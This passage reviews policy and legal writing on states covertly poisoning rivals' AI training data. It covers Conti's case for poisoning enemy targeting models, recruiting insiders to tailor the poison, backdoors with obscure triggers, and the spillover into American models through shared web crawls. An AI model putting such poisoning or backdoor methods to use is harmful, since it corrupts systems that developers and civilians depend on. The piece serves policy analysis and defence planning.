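Some writers want the United States to poison its rivals' data. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues for doing this covertly under the laws that govern intelligence operations. Poisoned data might, for example, make an enemy drone mistake American vehicles for something else. Conti expects poisoning to cost far less than defending against it. He also values the doubt it would create, because an opponent who no longer trusts a targeting system may go back to slower human decisions.

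Conti rates recruiting an engineer who works on the enemy's AI as the method most likely to succeed, though also the hardest and riskiest. Access to a foreign laboratory or contractor would also let an attacker tailor the poison to a particular model. Keeping a self-training loop off the web would not stop this kind of attack, which, unlike comment spam, doesn't depend on posting text there.

Damage from poisoning the open web would also be hard to confine to a rival's models. American, Chinese and Russian developers can all crawl the same pages, so text planted to damage a rival's model could end up in an American model's training data. A backdoor with an obscure trigger might do little accidental harm, but anyone who discovered the trigger could use it. Conti concedes that the United States is especially vulnerable to retaliation because it relies on open, commercial and foreign-derived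 datasets. Conti also warns that if a poisoned enemy system killed civilians, the enemy could blame the United States.

The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* considers whether American poisoning of Chinese data would break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. It concludes that the answer depends on the intended outcome, not on the corruption itself or whether the data is public or private. Secretly degrading a targeting model might be easier to defend legally than trying to force a change in government policy.

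Bresnick and Probasco also argue that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy, which would also affect civilians who rely on it. They describe AI systems that support military decisions in Russia, China and Israel, and note reports that Iran used commercial models to find and target American bases. Such uses give attackers more reason to interfere with widely used commercial models. These examples are evidence that such systems would make good targets, but not that anyone has successfully poisoned one. When discussing military effects, Hershkovitz repeatedly cites Conti's essay, which describes what poisoning could do but reports no battlefield case.

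Hershkovitz warns that even suspected poisoning could lead commanders to slow their decisions, overrule their systems or abandon them. Conti expects some of this too, but adds that an adversary might keep using a compromised system if it still produced destructive results. American behaviour so far is closer to Conti's second prediction. Congress named data poisoning as a risk in December 2025, and over the following year the Pentagon expanded its use of commercial models before publishing the required safeguards. A confirmed backdoor in a targeting system would test its tolerance for the risk much more severely. Hershkovitz advises agencies to prepare for one by assuming that some poisoning will occur and planning how to operate when they can't fully trust their AI.
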